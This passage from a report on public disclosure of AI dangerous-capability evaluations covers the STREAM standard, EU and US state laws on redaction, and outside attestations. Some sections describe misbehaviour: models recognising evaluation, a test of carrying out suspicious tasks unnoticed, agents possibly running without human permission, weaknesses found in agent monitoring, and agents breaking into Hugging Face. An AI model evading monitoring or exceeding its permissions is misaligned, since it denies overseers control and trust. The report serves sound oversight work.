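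The detailed checklist at the end of McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM paper is stricter on this point than the main text. For full credit, developers must confirm whether their report includes the highest score they obtained under any conditions, and state whether they checked for contamination.

For a human baseline, the report must give the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, the time allowed and the resources available. For full credit, it must also state how participants were recruited, the uncertainty of the scores, the incentives and the time people actually spent. Unmotivated experts can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and weak prompting can make it look safer.

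In STREAM's sample, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The sample model averages 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. From these intervals, a reader can estimate that the 14.7-point gap has an interval of roughly 3 to 26 points, so the experts' lead is probably real even though the two intervals overlap slightly. A reader given only the two averages could not make this estimate.

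A developer without a human baseline must explain why. Acceptable reasons include cost, legal limits, and evidence that earlier models already beat experts by a wide margin. The developer must also offer another comparison, such as the scores of earlier models or a threshold set by a panel of experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect in comparisons with other models. If each new model scores only slightly higher than the last, ability can reach a dangerous level without any single comparison looking alarming.

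Lastly, the developer must state what results would have led to a higher risk rating. In the sample text, the rating rises if at least three of these conditions hold:

- The model beats the average expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- It gives novices an uplift of at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers bypass its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
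- More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs stronger safeguards.

In the invented example, the stage 3 result (10 successes in 20 against 4 in 20) would just meet the uplift condition, but the pooled result for all four stages, 7.5 points, would not. The condition doesn't specify which result to use or whether the difference must be statistically significant, so a developer could decide both after seeing the data and still truthfully report that it had set the threshold in advance. Wording such as "at least 30 points at any one stage, whether or not the difference is significant" would specify both.

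For full credit, a developer must state whether it registered these conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, but the answer can be "no". Similarly, a developer can earn full credit for stating that its safety team had only two days to consider the results. Because the credit is for disclosure, readers have to judge for themselves how concerning these answers are.

STREAM also asks for a forecast of how much the model might improve over the next three to six months through better prompting and tools. For a model with open weights, the developer must add a second forecast covering the next 12 to 24 months. Developers must also report notable disagreements. In the sample, three of eight safety staff dissent from the risk rating, and the report summarises each person's argument.

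### Which criteria secrecy can affect

Most of this information would be useless to an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts, dropped or changed criteria that seemed too sensitive, and flagged several of the rest as likely to involve hazardous information. The table extends this by sorting all 28 criteria by how much a developer might reasonably need to withhold.

| Need for secrecy | Criteria | Reason |
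|---|---|---|
| Little or none (19) | Score thresholds; number and format of questions; origin of the answer key; graders and their agreement; the grading model and its validation; model version; scores and uncertainty; all five baseline criteria; results that would have changed the conclusion; forecast; time for review | They describe how careful the test was, not what was in it |
| Some, depending on the detail (6) | Threat model; instructions for human graders; instructions for grading models; results under other conditions; basis for the overall conclusion; disagreements | They could identify a bottleneck, reveal part of an answer or show which set-up produces dangerous output |
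| Often substantial (3) | Sample question and answer; safeguards and attempts to bypass them; elicitation methods | They may contain hazardous material or show how to get it from the model |

Even when meeting the 19 low-risk criteria, a developer can reveal hazardous information by adding too much detail. STREAM's sample baseline breaks down the microbiologists' scores by topic, and in a real report that breakdown could show which part of a pathway experts find hardest. The developer can avoid this by giving only the overall average, which is all the criterion requires.

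Under STREAM, a developer can omit information that is too sensitive to publish without losing points. The developer must explicitly confirm in the model report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party must provide a relevant attestation. McCaslin and colleagues allow this for any criterion, including those they did not flag, when the developer reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest.

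The rule varies for some criteria. Developers can redact a sample question without involving anyone else. They can omit methods of bypassing safeguards if they share them with at least one third party. If developers can't show that their elicitation was rigorous without revealing sensitive details, the third party should attest that it was. They can leave sensitive material out of their account of internal disagreements.

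In the invented example, the statement could read:

> We have withheld the four stage names and the model's answers at the affected stage. We gave both to a government agency, which confirms that the proxy task is a fair test of the skill needed at that stage and that the answers support our scores.

This fills the main gap in the public account of stage 3, which is that readers could not judge how closely the proxy resembled the hazardous task. "A government agency has reviewed our evaluations" would not satisfy the rule, because it doesn't specify what the agency saw. The credibility of a fuller statement would still depend on the agency's access and independence.

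Under this rule, an attested omission earns the same point as full publication, so two reports could both score 100% while one contains far less public information. Readers who look only at the score would miss this difference. Graders could show it by recording how many points depend on attestations. The developer also decides what counts as sensitive, which can include trade secrets, so it should give a reason for each omission.

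### Extra items for human uplift studies

An uplift study like the one in the invented example needs to do more than meet STREAM's criteria, because its results also depend on how people behave. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run such studies and published preliminary advice in an appendix.

| Subject | What to report | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How and why the evaluators chose the task and the measures; whether specialists advised them; the study's limitations | A harmless substitute, a short time limit or a single permitted technique may misrepresent the real pathway |
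| Participants | What "novice" meant in practice; recruitment; age, education, and experience of biology and AI | Company employees or people with security clearances may be more skilled than the actor in the threat model |
| Size | What effects the study could and could not detect | A small study may miss a large effect |
| Compliance | Steps taken to keep the groups separate; notable breaches | People in the comparison group may use chatbots at home or get help from participants who have the model |
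| AI use | Models, safeguards and tools available; training given | Participants may use the model badly, or rely on it so much that they forget to search the internet |

The comparison group is harder to set up now that many search engines include AI. Participants' pay also matters, because threat models often assume a persistent, highly motivated actor, and a bored participant doesn't represent one well. In a shared laboratory, one person's mistake can contaminate equipment and spoil the next person's samples. Training only the group with the model can also distort the result if the lessons include some biology. Evaluators can avoid this by training both groups.

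Several interviewees described a trade-off between studying a whole pathway and studying particular steps in depth. Many were highly sceptical of tasks done only on paper or a computer. Another warning was that participants might not realise they could upload photographs of their experiments to a chatbot. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues may not have realised this.

The public account of stage 3 in the previous section already includes the group sizes, the search tools, the safeguards and the four hours of training. To follow the appendix's advice, the developer would also report how it recruited participants, whom it counted as a novice, and how it kept the comparison group from using AI. It could report these details without hinting at what stage 3 is.

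For other aspects of these studies, McCaslin and colleagues refer evaluators to standards from medicine and social science. CONSORT covers the results of randomised trials, and SPIRIT covers their protocols. Public registries record researchers' plans before they collect data. But a registered plan could name the stages that the developer intends to withhold. In that case, it would be better to file the full plan with a trusted third party and publish only the thresholds and the method of analysis.

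### What other guidance adds

McCaslin and colleagues called their standard, STREAM, version 1 and expected to revise it. Reed and colleagues still described it as the current version in October 2025, and no later version or cybersecurity edition appears to have followed. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. It already has some requirements for tests in which a model acts by itself, such as reporting the number of subtasks and how success is defined. Until someone writes a cybersecurity edition, developers have to adapt STREAM or use more general guidance.

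The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance for automated benchmarks in any field. The guidance is meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the initial public draft, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026.

The NIST draft had apparently not been replaced by July 2026, when *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to it. The network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and it also produced the series containing the Canadian guidance on disclosure. Its guide builds on the NIST draft. The US agency's work had also fed into an earlier list of agreed practices, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI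 Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Agreement between the guide and the draft is therefore weaker evidence for a practice than agreement between independent documents would be.

The guide is for independent evaluators who run existing automated tests. It doesn't cover red-teaming, the interpretation of results, or human uplift studies (for which it recommends advice from RAND). Its only advice on keeping material private is that secret questions or answers reduce the risk of contamination, and it sets no rule for hazardous details. Under the guide, evaluators should document the methods they used in any jailbreaking attempts. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, those methods belong in a confidential record rather than the public report.

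The guide does explain how to keep records that an outside party could check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends saving the model's full inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. A developer that kept only the final scores would have little to show a government agency that asked for the withheld answers from stage 3.

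The guide also addresses prompt tuning, which STREAM covers only loosely. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on a set of questions, its score on those questions will overstate its general ability. The guide suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the test for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. This rule of thumb suits large tests better than the small private ones common in biology. Anthropic's test of 33 questions on biological weapons, for example, would have 7 to 10 left for the final result, and a score of 50% on 10 questions has a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 80%.

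A developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability could reasonably use all 33 questions for both purposes, because any resulting error would tend to make the model look more capable. The developer should disclose the reuse, since it would make the score a poor basis for comparison with other models.

Evaluators should also report any signs of evaluation awareness, where the model recognises that it is being tested, and discuss how this might have affected the result. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers this, although it was the main doubt that thezvi raised about GPT-6.2 Astra's weak performance at threat ideation.

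*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve reporting without giving developers another form to fill in. Its software collects published information on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, then shows readers what is missing. It gives no grades or pass marks. Technical readers can see exactly which settings are missing from a result, while other readers see a plain sentence saying, for example, that there is no record of how testers prompted the model.

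The software shows deliberate omissions and unrecorded information in the same way, so a developer that withheld a prompt for safety and obtained an attestation would look the same as one that lost the prompt. STREAM's omission rule distinguishes the two cases, but it depends on trusting the attestation. A separate label in the software, such as "withheld, seen by an outside party", would show readers the difference and let them decide whether to trust the attestation.

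Reuel and colleagues' results suggest that hazards explain few of the gaps in public reporting. They examined about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 93.9%, though neither setting would help someone make a weapon. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained an average of 0% of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries 16.6%. However, most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, and the software may treat a setting as missing if the developer published it somewhere the database does not cover.

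### Empty compliance and the burden on small teams

McCaslin and colleagues tried to write a checklist that developers couldn't complete without telling readers something useful. They asked specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. A developer could still lie, but a former employee could contradict a specific false claim more easily than a general assurance of quality.

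Some checklist items apply only in certain circumstances, such as when the graders disagreed about something important, and outsiders often can't tell whether a developer left out such an item or had nothing to report. A developer can also satisfy every criterion by accurately describing a worthless test. The checklist makes it more likely that the necessary facts are there, but someone with the relevant expertise still has to read the answers.

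Researchers also disagree about whether people will use checklists. Reuel and colleagues argue that they are tiring to complete, duplicate work and have seen little use. McCaslin and colleagues point to the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, introduced in 2019, and say that conferences have widely adopted such standards. Both accounts could be right, because a conference can reject a paper that lacks a checklist, while a company decides when to publish a model report unless a law or a customer sets conditions.

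The reporting takes fairly little work. STREAM includes a three-page template and reports that many of the criteria can be met in a few sentences. Developers can describe their threat models and usual elicitation methods once for all tests, and ask outside evaluators to complete the parts those evaluators know best. Running the experiments costs much more. In the sample baseline, 15 experts have eight hours each at $200 an hour, or $24,000 before bonuses.

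McCaslin and colleagues ask less of developers of less advanced models. Such a developer can replace the human baseline with evidence that a stronger model scores higher on the same test. It can also explain why it ran no tests under other conditions, instead of running them. Comparing against a stronger model works well for public benchmarks, but a small team may not have access to a large company's private test of hazardous skills, or know enough about the company's methods to make a fair comparison.

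The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices evaluators with limited money should prioritize. For public reporting, a small team could start with facts that each take one sentence to state and reveal nothing hazardous, such as the number of questions, the model version, the active safeguards and the score that would have caused concern.

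Small developers may find the omission rule harder to use than the rest of STREAM. A large developer may already work with a government institute that can examine withheld material, but a small one may not find a qualified reviewer before release. In that case, the small developer would lose points for withholding the same hazardous elicitation methods that the large one could withhold without penalty.

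## What the law requires and what it lets developers redact

Standards such as STREAM are voluntary, but the largest developers must now also report on dangerous capabilities by law. Under the European Union's rules, a regulator receives almost the whole record, and the public may get only a short summary. In California, New York and Illinois, the public summary is the main report, and developers keep the redacted material in their own files.

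### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can meet the extra duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

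Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human scores. The signatory must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

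The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except any that national security laws require. The report is normally due by launch. If the Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days, provided the signatory sends an interim version without delay. The interim version covers the reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risk landscape, so the Office may not see the test results until three weeks after launch.

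Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require them to mark or explain the removals. Neither ground explicitly covers information that is dangerous in itself, such as a pathogen's name, but a high-level description would rarely include one.

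The Code gives developers less control over what outside evaluators publish. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They can delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. That exception could cover the name of stage 3 in the invented example but would not cover an embarrassing score.

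### California

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, sets further duties for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

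Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A smaller company with a very capable model could therefore comply without mentioning biological weapons.

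A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

This definition excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. The exclusion resembles an uplift study's comparison with existing tools. The cyber part is narrower than most threat models because it seems to leave out a model that helps a human attacker who supervises it closely. A developer could find that its model gives such attackers large uplift and have no clear duty under SB 53 to summarise the finding.

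Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Developers do not have to send the Office the full evaluations behind a public release.

SB 53 lets developers redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Civil penalties can reach $1 million, according to the legislative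 tracker BillTrack50. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and does not count companies that only build on other developers' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

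Large developers will have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of third parties. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, they can remove "sensitive details" if they explain why, and they must keep the unredacted records for five years. The permitted grounds for redaction are probably close to California's, since the amendments aligned the two laws in many respects.

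New York's dedicated regulator will be a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the enforcement role the office will share with the state's Attorney General. Charges on large developers will help pay for oversight. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that lawmakers dropped third-party audits from the final version of the law.

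Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

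The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that predates the governor's signature, largely copies California's transparency reports and redaction rules. It also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check their claims more easily. The private auditor may see unredacted material, but the state receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer must publish that redacted copy, with a summary of the findings, within 30 days of receiving the report.

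The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the bill that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor could conclude that a redaction was not "necessary". This does not make the auditor responsible for deciding whether an evaluation's conclusion was correct.

### The four regimes compared

The Illinois column follows the engrossed bill, except for the start dates.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
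|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with the Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
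| Content on dangerous capabilities | All relevant results, with methods and samples | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments and results |
| What the authority gets | Unredacted Model Report | Summaries about internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours | Summaries about internal use; redacted audit report; incident reports within 72 hours |
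| What the public gets | Summary, if necessary | Transparency report with summaries | Transparency report with summaries | Transparency report with summaries; redacted audit report |
| Grounds for redaction | Keeping safeguards effective; commercial sensitivity | Trade secrets; cybersecurity; public safety; national security; other laws | "Sensitive details" | Same as California |
| Must the developer explain redactions? | Not under the Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
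| How long it keeps the full version | Evaluation records for at least 10 years after launch | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; audit report for 5 years after the model's deployment ends |

The incident reports in the table concern actual events, such as deaths or the theft of a model, rather than test results.

### The invented example under two laws

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and releases the model from the invented example in both the EU and California. The model helped novices at stage 3, where 10 of 20 succeeded with it, compared with 4 of 20 without it.

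The AI Office would receive the names of all four stages, the success counts, the scoring method, and the reasons for releasing the model with filters. It would also get a random sample of participants' chats. The following estimates assume that the developer has one chat record for each of the 20 people who used the model at each stage. If each stage counts as a separate evaluation, five random records from stage 3 have about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 10 successes. If the whole study counts as one evaluation, five records drawn from all 80 have only about a 50% chance of including at least one of those 10.

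The Code does not specify how to divide a study into evaluations. However, it also requires developers to supply any records that materially affect the understanding of a risk, so the developer should send successful chats from stage 3 whether or not they are in the sample.

The EU public could get something as short as this:

> In tests, the model improved novices' performance on part of one route to severe biological harm. We have released it with filters that block requests for such help.

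These two sentences arguably meet the requirement for a high-level description. They don't say how large the improvement was, or that the developer has withheld anything.

In California, the developer would have to summarise the assessment and its results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The adequate version of the public account given earlier would comfortably do this, but its statement that a government agency has the stage names would be true only if the developer had volunteered them. If the developer published the report in December 2026, it could say this instead:

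> We have redacted the names of the four stages on public-safety grounds, because they could show attackers where the model is useful. We will keep the unredacted text until at least December 2031.

The Office of Emergency Services would receive no further information about this release, so its staff would know only what is public about stage 3.

The developer might also try to publish in California the vague version, which described "limited uplift on some tasks". SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for a summary. Calling a rise from 20% to 50% "limited" could count as a misleading statement, but the state would need the underlying figures to prove it. The duties to explain and retain apply when a developer redacts information in a document. A developer that wrote a vague summary from the start, leaving out the whole study, has arguably redacted nothing. It would then have fewer obligations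 than a developer that blacked out one name.

### Weaknesses in the redaction rules

Under the American laws, developers can redact material to protect public safety or trade secrets, so readers of a single notice citing both grounds would not know which applied to each redaction. A developer can avoid this by labelling each redaction with its ground. SB 53 arguably requires this already, since developers must justify "the redaction", but a company could read the phrase more loosely.

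Someone also has to check that the stated reason for a redaction is genuine. The AI Office can do this by comparing the public summary with the full report. California would first have to obtain the redacted text from the developer.

A regulator that has the full version still needs staff who can understand it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter raised this problem in a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, warning that existing staff were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They also recommended much higher pay and faster recruitment to help the Office compete with the UK's AI Security Institute for staff.

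The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If each provider had one such model, that would mean 10 to 30 updates a year, on top of the reports for new models. The workload could grow well beyond this. The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

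Sending details to a government can also expose them to freedom-of-information requests. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and certain employees' reports from California's public records law. The stage names from a public release fit none of these categories, so a developer that volunteered them would need another exemption. It should settle with the agency whether one applies before sending anything.

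Illinois's engrossed bill has wider exemptions, covering auditors' working papers and any unredacted audit report in the state's possession. The second exemption is odd because the bill gives the state access only to a redacted report. In the EU, confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act apply to what signatories send to the AI Office.

Classified findings could be missing even from the AI Office's copy. If US secrecy law barred a developer from sharing a result abroad, the Code would allow the developer to redact it. The European Commission also lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among acceptable test methods, so a developer could instead report a result on a harmless substitute. The Office would then have to judge the substitute without knowing what classified material it replaced.

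Export controls are a less clear case. They can restrict sending technical information abroad even when it is not secret, but the Code's exception mentions only national security laws, so a developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether export controls count. The problem is smaller in California, where developers may redact to comply with any federal or state law. But they need to explain such a redaction only as far as the underlying concern allows, so the notice might contain almost nothing.

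### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that enforcement starts only in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025.

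Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement in New York, and Illinois's law takes effect the same month. Before then, only the EU and California regimes could produce an enforcement case or a formal dispute over a redaction. California's first public report on safety incidents is due from January 2027, but it will contain only anonymised, combined information and is therefore unlikely to show whether any particular redaction was justified.

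## Checking evidence that the public cannot see

In the invented example, the developer says publicly that a government agency has the names of the four stages. Readers may never see those names or the model's answers at stage 3, so they rely on the agency to tell them whether the harmless proxy task resembles the real one.

STREAM gives credit for a withheld detail if an independent party attests to it, and from 2028 Illinois will require outside audits of compliance. In both cases, readers need to know how the reviewer reached its conclusion.

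### What an attestation has to contain

If the agency said only that it had reviewed the evaluation and found it sound, readers could not tell whether it had spent a month with the chat records or an hour in a presentation. The table gives a more useful statement, with invented details.

| Point | What the agency could write |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | "We read the unredacted report, including the stage names, and rescored the answers of all 20 people who used the model at the affected stage." |
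| What it asked for and did not get | "We asked to test the model ourselves without safeguards. The developer refused on security grounds." |
| Whether it agrees | "We agree that the model helps novices at that stage. We think the study was too small to clear the other three." |
| Who paid | "We paid our own costs." |
| Who could edit the text | "The developer could ask us to remove trade secrets, and asked for no changes. It could not block publication." |
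| Whether the redactions change the conclusion | "The withheld text supports the published conclusion. A reader who saw it would not rate the risk higher." |

The refused request is informative because the developer chose which documents to give the agency. The agency can vouch for the scoring, but it did not learn whether better prompting would have produced more successes. A reviewer that received everything it requested should say so and describe what it requested, because reviewers that request little are rarely refused.

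The last point is materiality, or whether the redacted text would change a reader's view of the conclusion. A redaction can be both justified and material. For example, the developer may have good reason to withhold the name of stage 3 even if biologists would consider the finding far more serious once they knew it. The agency should then tell readers that the name matters, and whether the published risk rating accounts for it.

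### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices

These terms are easier to agree on before anyone knows the results. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has written a standard for this purpose called AEF-1. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and it is dated 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded and chairs the Forum.

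SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. The account covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparency and sensitive information. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it uses the questions in BioTIER that models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments.

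Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. They cannot remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio's other practices cover most of the points in the table. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, lists the versions it received, and tells readers if its access was inadequate. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses which arrangement applied. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

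The exception for business information could still let a developer withhold the prompting method behind an alarming score by claiming it was confidential, which would make the score hard to interpret. Readers' main protection would then be SecureBio's statement on materiality. SecureBio also wrote BioTIER and checks its own compliance with AEF-1, so a second organisation would have to confirm that it complies.

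### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has published reviews that show what a detailed attestation looks like. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might itself take actions that lead to a catastrophe. This differs from the risk of a person misusing the model, but the reviewer must also vouch for text that readers can't see.

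Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had removed from the public report, along with a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR assessed the scope of the redactions, the reasons Anthropic gave for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redactions mattered to its disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and thought "public safety and operational security" would be a more accurate label for the fifth. These are small corrections, but a reader with only the public report could not have made them. METR also concluded that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat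 and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, and the redacted text had little influence on its view. It was less satisfied with some of Anthropic's reasoning, which cited a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It found the original answers in Anthropic's public system card, so anyone could have made this objection.

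Anthropic privately told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

The risk report did not include this information, and METR did not assess whether it should have. METR's verdict on redactions covers only the five marked passages. A developer can therefore avoid the scrutiny given to marked redactions by leaving information out of a report entirely, even when an outside reviewer has seen both the omitted and the redacted material.

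METR also disclosed how much control Anthropic had over the review. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the text before publication, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. According to METR, the removed information was not relevant to any major conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only. The review gives no information about who paid for METR's work.

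METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February 2026. Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR released both versions of its review and listed the differences, so readers can see which objections led to changes.

In May, METR (2026) again published both an original and an updated version of a review, this time of Anthropic's case on the risks of automated research. It promised another update if changes in Anthropic's final public text affected METR's opinions. This is a sensible precaution because a review of a draft may not apply to the final text.

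### When omissions go unmarked

Later that month METR released a broader study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not make such an operation highly robust against efforts to stop it.

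Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the final text, so METR had more independence than in its review of Opus 4.6.

The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR noted an omission only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to those conclusions. It acknowledges that the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag each one.

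METR may well have been right about each detail, but readers use supporting details to check a conclusion, and losing twenty minor ones could leave them much less able to do so even if no single one matters. A reviewer could easily address this without revealing anything hazardous by publishing a count, such as "The companies removed 20 passages that supported our claims and none that weakened them."

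METR also let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left, the public report could look the same. Readers therefore cannot tell from a company's absence whether it declined to take part or withdrew because it disliked what METR found.

### Working inside the developer

The reviews so far rely mostly on material that developers send out. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one bug within a day of hearing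 about it.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

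Charnock and colleagues focus on companies' internal use of AI, but they suggest that embedded evaluators could also test for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones. In the invented example, agency staff could read the model's stage 3 answers on a company computer in a locked room. US courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where experts inspect source code on the owner's secured computers and take no copies away.

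This would reduce the risk of a leak, and the agency would hold no copy that someone could request under freedom-of-information law. But the agency could not recheck the answers if doubts arose later, and the developer might control the agency's notes. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much such control could undermine a reviewer's independence.

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. A bare statement can mislead, because people may take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator controlling the text and the developer having only a narrow right to redact. The developer should also explain any refusal of access to the evaluator and publish its response to the recommendations.

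When a finding is too sensitive to publish but too serious to leave with the team that made the mistake, the paper recommends that evaluators report it first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or another oversight body. As a later step, the paper suggests adding a government body for particularly serious concerns that the company fails to resolve.

Industry has described outside review more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents it as a complement to internal assessment, for use "where appropriate".

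### Levels of assurance

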